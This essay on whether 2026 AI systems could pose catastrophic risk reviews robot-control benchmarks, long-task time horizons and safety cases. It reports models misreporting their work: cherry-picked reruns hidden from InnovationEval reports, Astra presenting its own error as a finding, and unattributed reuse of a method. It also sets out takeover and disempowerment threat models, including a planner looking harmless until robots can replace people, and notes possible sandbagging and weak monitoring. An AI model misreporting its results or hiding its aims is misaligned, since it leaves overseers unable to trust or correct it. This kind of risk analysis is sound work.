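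Robot demonstrations take a lot of work to collect. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's creator describes the usual method, in which someone steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and developers train a model on the recordings. People have put vast amounts of text on the internet for purposes other than training AI, but hardly anyone records their exact hand movements while washing dishes.

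RT-2's demonstrations contained roughly 82 million action tokens, assuming each lasted 30 seconds, with three commands a second and seven numbers per command. A billion-parameter language model at the EU's threshold for general-purpose AI trains on about 17 trillion tokens, some 200,000 times as many. Recordings from one robot may also work poorly for training another, because their joints and sensors differ. Developers are getting better at adapting models to new robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that one of Google DeepMind's models can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

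### Driving the joints or supervising a controller

A general model might avoid the shortage of data if what it learned from text and pictures carried over to robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study from July, tested twelve language models on this. The models controlled simulated toys, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm. In some tests they chose the motor forces or gripper movements one step at a time. In others they wrote a control program, trained a new controller, or gave orders to one that was already trained.

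| Task | Method of control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid stands up after a collapse | Motor commands or the model's own program | No model ever succeeded |
| Four-legged robot keeps its balance | The model's own program | Nearly two seconds for the best models |
| Arm does 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove | Gripper movements, one at a time | 0% to 5.5% |
| Four-legged robot does 11 navigation tasks | Speed and direction, with a trained controller moving the legs | Best score 54 out of 100 |

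The models were too slow to balance in real time, which takes about 83 commands a second. They produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulated physics in the walking tests while each model generated its next command. The results in the first two rows are therefore a best case.

On the kitchen tasks, the models did far better when they supervised MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed each movement for the language model to accept, change or replace, but every model still did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, often overrode proposals that would have worked. Its interventions were more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts at these. The test is small, with 36 attempts per model, but it suggests that a broad model can sometimes detect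 when a specialist is failing and try something else.

The models' biggest problem was knowing where things were. A movable cursor that reported the distance to whatever it touched raised Mythos Preview's success on ten kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%, and a compass heading improved navigation for every model. Berman and colleagues also replaced the camera images with written descriptions from another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so for models that see fairly well, the descriptions leave out information needed to operate a robot.

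The team also let models steer a real four-legged robot around an office. Models could find a table marked with a blue X about 25 feet away, though they often stopped the robot short of it, and older models sometimes steered past it. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until someone stopped it. No model completed a loop of the corridors.

### Astra controls the gripper itself

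The finding that language models mostly fail at direct control was out of date within two months. Researchers found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could specify gripper positions well enough to control a robot without a VLA. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 22.48% of the time across 42 tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark, which ranked it above 40 publicly available robot models. GPT-5.5 did much worse with the same interface. Astra was strongest on unfamiliar tasks and weak at precise or two-handed work, and the researchers had to halt their trials on real robots because of unsafe movements.

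*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) also found a large lead over existing methods. It adds that the usual step limits can make Astra look weaker than it is, and that the results depend heavily on the harness.

GPT-6 Astra is extremely slow at controlling movement. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. That comes to 2 hours and 46 minutes, over 300 times slower than real time. Speed matters less when nothing moves between decisions, as in following spoken-style route instructions, which Astra did successfully 92% of the time.

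Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is much better. The robotics company XDOF gave both models 16 tasks on real two-armed robots and repeated each task 30 times, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI (*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型*, 2026). Average success rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in two months. The new model tied a knot in a rope. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts.

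Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests in an index and ranks language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Yet on the hardest tasks in a RoboDojo test with real robots, the best language model finishes only one in ten, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Playground, whose business is evaluating robot models, calculates that the share could reach nine in ten within a year if progress continues at the pace since September, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. These estimates are far enough apart that it would be unwise to rely on either.

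It isn't clear how much of this skill comes from generality. Across 21 language models, those that code better usually control robots better too. But GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher at controlling robots than its coding scores predict, which on Playground's scale multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground suggests that developers have started training their models specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this. If so, physical skill depends partly on whether companies choose to train for it, and a broad model wouldn't necessarily have it.

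In a pilot study, *VICTR* (2026) found Astra already capable at planning for two robot arms, but concluded that "physical execution remains the bottleneck" and that models built for robots still handle execution better than Astra does.

### A simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026) tests whether a language model can control the whole body of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice rounds, from which it may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

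The robot has to play a melody on a toy piano, make a checkmating move, add a number on an abacus, carry a box to a shelf, load a dishwasher, load a washing machine, fit a part onto a cart, pour water through a coffee dripper, water plants, and walk to a goal without disturbing a package. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

Astra's successes are concentrated in a few tasks. It succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus and cart tasks, and every model completed every walk. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of the other 60 episodes. All the models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes, and none left any laundry in the machine. Clothes are hard to simulate as well as to grasp, so the laundry result may partly reflect the test itself.

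The practice rounds make this a fairer test of adaptation than one with fixed scenes. But it is still a simulation, and Artificial Analysis calls it a research preview.

### Gemini Robotics, task by task

Google DeepMind builds models specifically for robots. Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, pairs a vision-language-action model (VLA) with a second model that talks to people, plans and tracks progress. It was the company's first model to control an entire humanoid, including the legs. In the announcement, Parada describes Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot walking to a table, picking up a watering can and placing it in a bin on a low shelf. The announcement gives no success rate for this task, but humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates from the company's own charts.

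| Robot | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Pick things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick things up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo with SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Ziplock-bag task | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Dustpan task | 32% |
| Franka Duo arms with grippers | Pick things up and put them down | 74.2% |

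Small changes to a task greatly affect how often the robot succeeds. It succeeds far more often at unscrewing a bulb than at screwing one in, probably because screwing one in requires lining up the thread. When objects are on the floor instead of a shelf, its success rate falls by 30 percentage points.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on 10 November. According to a report by the Chinese news site ifeng, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquids. Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. These are relative gains, so a 100% gain could mean a rise from 40% to 80% or from 4% to 8%. The company's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity" but gives no success rate.

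On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, an Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into sorted containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time.

### Why 96% in a factory says little about a home

The factory trial involved a known set of parts in known places, and developers had time to prepare. Song (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, quotes Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, as saying that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped little on the real line. The 96% therefore came from training for this job.

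A simple formula shows why the figure doesn't carry over. Let f be the share of situations that resemble the robot's training, s₁ its success rate in those, and s₂ its success rate in the rest. Its overall success rate is

S = f × s₁ + (1 − f) × s₂

On a production line, f is close to 1, so the measured rate depends almost entirely on s₁. If f is 0.99, raising s₂ from 40% to 90% adds only half a percentage point. In a stranger's home, f might be 0.3. With s₁ at 96%, the same change in s₂ would raise the robot's overall rate from 57% to 92%. The factory result alone therefore can't distinguish a robot that would achieve 57% in the home from one that would achieve 92%.

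The companies also haven't disclosed how many trials they ran. If a robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. Even with a true rate of 96% per step, a robot that couldn't recover from mistakes would finish a twenty-step chore only 44% of the time.

This is only partly reassuring about misuse. A burglar's robot would have to cope with somebody else's building, but a person who wanted a robot to do dangerous laboratory work could arrange the laboratory to suit it, as a car maker arranges a production line. Berman and colleagues already consider a fixed arm controlled by a language model plausible in laboratories and light manufacturing.

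### "AI has no body"

The objection is that an AI system is software, so it can't hold a weapon, grow a virus or guard a building, and people can always switch it off. This differs from the claim that intelligence requires a body, since a system could be extremely intelligent and still be unable to act physically.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) that a body is only one channel of influence. Software can also act through computer networks, organisations and the people who operate machines. A payment can get goods moved, a command to an industrial controller can open a valve, and software can drive a hacked vehicle without hands. In these cases the physical equipment already exists and is connected to a computer.

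Sienicki and Sienicki support this with two research systems, ReAct and Toolformer, in which language models use software tools. They concede that neither shows an AI running critical infrastructure reliably. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence for the network route, but stealing data does little to show that an AI could wreck a power grid.

Hired or deceived people can do physical work for an AI, as the stranger in the laboratory does in Yudkowsky's takeover scenario. They have skills that no robot has, including the ability to work in any building. An AI might also influence events through people who believe they are in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a reviewer who approves recommendations without the time or knowledge to check them offers little protection, even though a human formally makes every decision.

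But relying on people is risky, because helpers can refuse, make mistakes, ask what the work is for or call the police. If each of twenty helpers independently had a 5% chance of reporting the plan, there would be only a 36% chance that none of them did. Capable robots would remove that risk, so better robotics could make some plans more dangerous even if people could already do all the physical work.

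The claim that people can simply switch the system off also depends on several conditions, which Sienicki and Sienicki list. People must be able to notice, locate and isolate the dangerous activity, someone must have the authority to act, and essential services must have a fallback that doesn't depend on the same system. These conditions are easily met for one machine in a laboratory, but any of them could fail for a system that runs in many data centres and supports hospitals and banks. A cascade started by a single command may also continue after the AI that sent the command has been shut down.

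So the objection fails in general, but it is much stronger against a system that would have to keep operating after humans were gone.

### Power, chips and repair

People do much of the physical work that keeps data centres running. Data centres need constant electricity, which means power stations need fuel or maintenance and crews have to repair lines after storms. Processors and cooling pumps wear out. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and they depend on specialised machines, very pure materials and transport from many countries. Much of this work involves cables, tight fittings and sites that differ from one another, which are hard for current robots to handle.

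The self-sustaining AI that Hendrycks and colleagues describe could buy these services as long as people were selling them. An AI that had killed or driven away the workers would need machines to do all of this work, including repairing the machines.

Suppose that every hour of robot work creates r hours of upkeep at human speed, and that robots take k times as long as people to do that upkeep. The share of their working time that is left for everything else is

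1 − r × k

If r is 0.05, or three minutes of upkeep per hour at human speed, robots three times slower than people have 85% of their time left to work on power lines and chip factories. Robots twenty times slower spend all their time on upkeep, and any slower than that can't keep themselves running. Astra's simulated walk was over 300 times slower than real time. Faster computing would help, but the robots would also have to succeed at repairs nobody had prepared them for, and they would still need spare parts.

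This makes it very hard to imagine an AI using the robots of 2026 to replace humanity and keep itself running. It doesn't rule out human extinction, because an AI might not plan for its own survival, and a person using AI to make a pathogen wouldn't need the AI to survive. But the claim that AI could cause extinction needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people are widely dispersed and can adapt, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors.

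An AI could also take control without replacing anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as a distinct catastrophe, in which humanity loses lasting influence over its future but may survive and even prosper. People would then keep running the power stations and chip factories, for pay or under pressure. The AI's dependence on these workers would restrain it only if they knew they had this leverage and could act together.

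### Where weak robots are a barrier

| Kind of threat | Do the limits of present robots stop it? |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation | No |
| A pathogen that AI helps to design and people make | No, though people need the materials and skill |
| A pathogen that AI makes without human help | Largely, but less so in a laboratory arranged for robots |
| Taking and holding territory with robots alone | Yes |
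| Permanent human disempowerment | No, if people keep the infrastructure running |
| An AI that outlasts humanity | Yes |

The barrier in the last row could also affect a planner's behaviour before the planner reaches it. A planner that needs people for electricity and repairs has a reason to avoid harming them on a large scale, and to look harmless, until robots can take over that work. Governments that treat weak robotics as protection would therefore want to know how well robots can maintain power and computing equipment without help. None of the tests here measures that, and success at sorting brackets or playing a toy piano is weak evidence of it.

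## Can current systems do long and varied work on their own?

Running a power station or a chip factory takes months of connected work, and so would many of the plans that could harm a whole society. As well as the skills for each stage, a system doing this work needs to notice its own mistakes, adjust when circumstances change, and remember what it learned days earlier. By late 2026 the best models could often finish software tasks that take a person about a week, but they were much less dependable on work that calls for judgement.

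### One mistake in a hundred

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. A 1,000-step task would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Small gains in reliability therefore go a long way. At 99% per step, the system has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of getting through 138, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can manage.

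If the system checks its work and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance of finishing the 100-step task rises to 90%. But if the checker also breaks 1% of the steps that were already right by "correcting" them, the chance falls to 33%, which is worse than not checking. Claude Mythos Preview had a similar problem when it supervised a robot controller and overrode movements that would have worked.

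The timing of the checks matters too. If a perfect test checks the work so far and the system redoes whatever fails, testing only at the end of the 100 steps means the system needs 273 steps on average to get a correct result. Testing after every ten steps reduces the average to 111. For a 1,000-step task, the average is about 23 million steps with one test at the end and 1,106 with a test every ten steps. Programming suits this approach because an agent can run tests after each change and restore an earlier version, but negotiation doesn't, because nobody can take back a message that the other side has read.

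All of this assumes that the system can recognise a mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much the models it was evaluating could write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. After a mistake like that, the conclusion will be wrong even if every later step is correct. Asking the same model to review the work may not help much, because it may repeat the same false assumption.

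### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a "time horizon". Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise and gave the same tasks to models. The method then fits a curve to each model's results:

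chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's capabilities index. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human hours, not how long the model runs.

A model can have a long time horizon at 50% reliability but a short one at high reliability. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% would complete 80% of ten-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. The 24-minute horizon may matter more to a company that wants to leave the model alone with its accounts. An attacker who can easily retry might accept 50%.

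The measured horizons have grown fast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, includes tests relevant to how much AI could speed up AI research. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites reporting by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would grow from a week to a month in about seven and a half months.

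These numbers are imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks, that METR had often estimated rather than measured how long people take on them, and that the best models could do nearly all of its tasks. METR had already revised its tasks and moved to new testing software in January. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new setup, they changed somewhat but mostly stayed within their earlier margins of error.

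The trend seems more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which for a 40-hour horizon means a range of 17 to 92 hours. It is also unclear from the data whether METR used stronger testers on the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would take a typical expert longer than estimated, and the newest models' horizons would be too low.

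A deeper problem is that difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily again. A modest improvement could therefore move a model from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon, but the same tenfold gain from 30 minutes to five hours took far more improvement. By this measure, the recent doublings of the time horizon represent more progress than some of the early ones.

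METR's November update also covers tasks that depend on judgement, on which the models did badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. The likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and less well for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

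This difference matters for judging which dangers are close. It is usually easy to check whether a break-in has worked, so hacking is among the tasks at which models improve fastest. Keeping up a political deception for a year depends mostly on judgement, and the only test may be the target's reaction, which comes too late to repair a mistake.

### Would an employer accept the work?

Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own work, in a study that Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

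Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score in October, at 65%. The score is the share of requirements the work met, and 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Hong and colleagues stress that someone would have had to reject or revise every output. They also warn that 65% does not mean the models are nearly two-thirds of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier requirements first. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results.

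Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models tested fell short of the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general capabilities index. Still, the range of tasks that models can do is growing. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

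Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, but agents score even lower on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, while the best agent at the index's launch scored 2.5%. The newer models also had better supporting software, so improvements in the models don't explain the whole increase. Many of the projects require a drawing, a video or a 3D model, so the index tests the models' weak visual perception as well as their ability to keep working on a long task.

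Office workflows involve less design but more connected systems. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a test of agents working in live business software for areas such as personnel, IT support and customer service. The test grades only the final state of the databases, so an agent gets no credit for sensible steps if a record ends up wrong. Fable 5 came first at 51%, one point ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

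High overall scores on professional tasks can also hide weaknesses. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity, but consider it bad at software engineering. An agent doing varied work will eventually reach its weakest field, and the overall ranking won't show which field that is.

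None of these tests measures whether a model could do severe harm. A chart that doesn't meet Epoch's house style could still be good enough for a criminal, and a fraudulent website can succeed with mediocre graphics. But the results count against the idea that current models could run a large, varied operation for weeks without anyone stepping in to fix problems.

### When the situation keeps changing

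Strategy games test persistence under changing conditions with fewer resources. In *Slay the Spire*, a player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of battles, and an early choice can cause a loss much later. In Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark, a model plays the game through the screen for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with Astra winning 98%.

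At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data included a lot about it. To check how much this helped, the researchers also tested the sequel, released in 2026. At the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, Astra won 35% of runs, while top players win about 95%. The models evidently do more than repeat old advice. But they play far better when they can make a few poor decisions and still win, as would be expected if errors accumulate over a run.

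### Rediscovering a method in 3,000 GPU-hours

Research combines nearly everything that makes long work difficult. A researcher has to choose an idea, build it, test it, work out why it failed and decide whether to continue. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch test of the whole process. Working without internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The target was the improvement that human researchers had achieved in a recent paper neither model had seen.

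On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human improvement. But its method slowed training, and the figure was 15% after adjusting for that. Much of the method seems to have come from earlier work. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as a success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and luck moves each run up or down by about one point (one standard deviation). The best of ten runs will then score about 51.5, which looks like a small improvement. The models' own records show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report.

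Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, which should have made the task much easier, but they still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. So the difficulty is not only in having ideas. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

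InnovationEval compares the models with only one innovation, so it can't show how they would do across AI research as a whole. The misleading reports may be the more general problem. If a person has to check every result, an agent that works for a week saves much less than a week of work. Such errors would also hinder an AI with a harmful plan of its own, since a system that misjudges its own progress will act on the false result at the next stage.

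### Weights, context and notes

People do a job better after six months than on their first day. Whether an AI system improves in the same way depends on where it stores what it learns.

A model's weights hold what it learned in training but usually stay fixed afterwards, so the model doesn't retain lessons from later work unless its developer trains it again. Extra training can also damage existing skills. For example, training a small text model on images made it worse at school mathematics.

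A model's context is everything it receives as it works, including its instructions, tool results and earlier reasoning. The model can use this material immediately, but the space is limited. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens a minute would fill a million-token context in a little over eight hours. To continue for 40 hours, its harness would have to discard or summarise old material several times. If each summary had a 95% chance of preserving a particular detail, the detail would survive five summaries 77% of the time. The lost detail could be an instruction not to touch the backup server, and the agent would have no way to detect the loss.

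Notes are files outside the model that the agent can reread after its context is gone. They can last for years and pass from one model to its successor. However, the agent has to write down the right things and find them when they matter. A note can also preserve a mistake, as when Opus 4.7 carried a false theory of teleportation from one game level to the next.

In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories in their AGI score. They regard very long contexts and outside search as workarounds that hide this gap, and suggest that an add-on set of weights that keeps adjusting to experience might be a better solution.

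The workarounds have become much better since then. GPT-6 Astra, for example, mastered ARC-AGI-3 once its harness preserved its private reasoning between moves. In the simulated humanoid test, models carried lessons from five practice rounds into new scenes through notes and code alone. Neither result required changing the model's weights. A strict grader might therefore still give a current model zero for memory storage, but someone grading the whole system would have to give it some credit.

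Notes work best for facts and procedures that fit into words. Although Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, the model still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean and simple one. Human designers develop this taste through months of practice and correction, which a file of instructions may not replace.

Learning through notes has a safety advantage, because people can read and delete the notes. If a model kept updating its weights as it worked, it would gradually become different from the model its developer had tested, and the test results would apply to it less and less.

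### Guessing when nobody is checking

An agent that doesn't know something can look it up, ask someone, stop or guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The firm calls this the "hallucination rate" and calculates it as a share of only the questions the model fails to answer correctly. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59% therefore gives a wrong answer to about 18% of all the questions.

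The rates below come from the firm's articles *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and, for GPT-6.2 Astra, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The last column is a made-up example in which an agent needs 100 facts for a job and has a 5% chance of not knowing any given fact.

| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Chance of no false facts in the job |
|---|---|---|
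| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 82% |

Unlike in the example, the four models differ in how much knowledge they have, and a model with good tools can look up much of what it lacks. But the tools help only if the model detects that it needs them. A user in a conversation may notice a false answer and object, but in unsupervised work the answer goes into a spreadsheet or a program, where it looks the same as a true one, and later steps build on it.

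### When a safety argument relies on weakness

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims it didn't intend. METR examined this claim in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted version.

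In October, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

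A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A simple version for misalignment multiplies three probabilities:

risk = P(harmful aims) × P(able to carry out a catastrophic plan) × P(safeguards fail)

With invented values of 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 1 in 2,000. If the model's ability rises from 1% to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1 in 40. To bring it back to 1 in 2,000, the developer would have to make harmful aims or failed safeguards fifty times less likely. Even demonstrating such a reduction would be difficult, and a more capable model may also be better at defeating the safeguards.

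Arguments based on the weakness of current systems also go out of date quickly. METR's review came about three months after the mid-July cut-off for Anthropic's evidence. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they would have grown by nearly 80% in that time. Earlier in November, according to Newsroom America, a heavily redacted METR study had suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, future limits could disappear sooner than past trends imply.

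A developer can still use this kind of argument if it specifies what the model can't do, how large the margin is, and which test result would invalidate the argument. The tests should use the best available harness and allow for a misaligned model that deliberately does badly. Because the margins of error on long tasks have become so wide, the developer would need its evidence about alignment and safeguards ready well before the model reaches the measured limit.

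Models will probably not overcome all their current limits at the same time. If they keep improving fastest at work that a program can check, a safety case that relies on their being poor hackers will fail before one that relies on their poor judgement. OpenAI has already placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level of cyber risk, so the argument that models are too weak at hacking to be dangerous largely no longer holds.

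## Must the generality sit in a single model?

Most AI tests score a single model, sometimes with a harness around it. But a company or an attacker can connect several models and divide the work among them, as when a language model supervises a robot controller. If limited systems can do together what none can do alone, a general threat might not require any single model to be broad.

### Drexler's AI services

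Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general AI need not be a single agent. It could be a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task, such as translating text or designing a machine part. Some services would coordinate others, and some would develop new ones. Human organisations already divide work this way. A chemical company hires different people for organic chemistry, finance and customer relations, because each can learn and do their job without knowing much about the other fields.

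Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, where similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region, like a tile. To match a task to a service, software could represent them as vectors q and k and choose the service with the highest

similarity = (q · k) ÷ (|q| × |k|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A task that falls in a gap between tiles goes to a slower and more expensive service, which trains a new system to fill the gap. Because the collection can extend itself, it would be general in both range and learning.

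Drexler's assumption that the individual parts would be narrow has proved less accurate. In 2019 he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. Today a single language model can draft contracts, write software and find flaws in cryptography.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies a similar idea to agents that use tools and communicate with one another. According to its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general ability may first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually AGI. One reason is that frontier models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. A patchwork could include people if the agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow or physical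 jobs.

### One task, three models

Suppose a detergent company wants to choose the best of 96 enzyme variants for cold-water washing. It has the variants' amino-acid sequences, some published papers, and a photo of a test plate with 96 wells, where a deeper yellow means a more active enzyme. A text-only language model coordinates the work. This invented example follows the pattern of one from Tomašev and colleagues, in which a coordinator writes a financial report using agents that find company filings, extract the figures and analyse the trends.

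1. The coordinator reads the papers and splits the job into subtasks. If it forgets to mention cold water, the other models can't take it into account.
2. A vision model examines the photo and returns a list of active wells. The shades of yellow become "yes" or "no", and glare may look like colour.
3. A protein model predicts each variant's stability from its sequence. It has no input for detergent or water temperature, so its predictions may not hold in a washing machine.
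4. The coordinator receives one stability score per variant, without the details behind it.
5. The coordinator compares the two sets of results, asks for another look where they conflict, and recommends a variant. It can't see for itself whether glare caused a conflict.

If each well is equally likely to have any of 16 shades, the exact colours contain 96 × log₂ 16 = 384 bits of information. The yes-or-no list contains at most 96 bits, so it omits at least 288. The coordinator can't recover the missing information by reasoning from the list, and would have to have the vision model process the photo again.

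Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn this into a general argument. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent could read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

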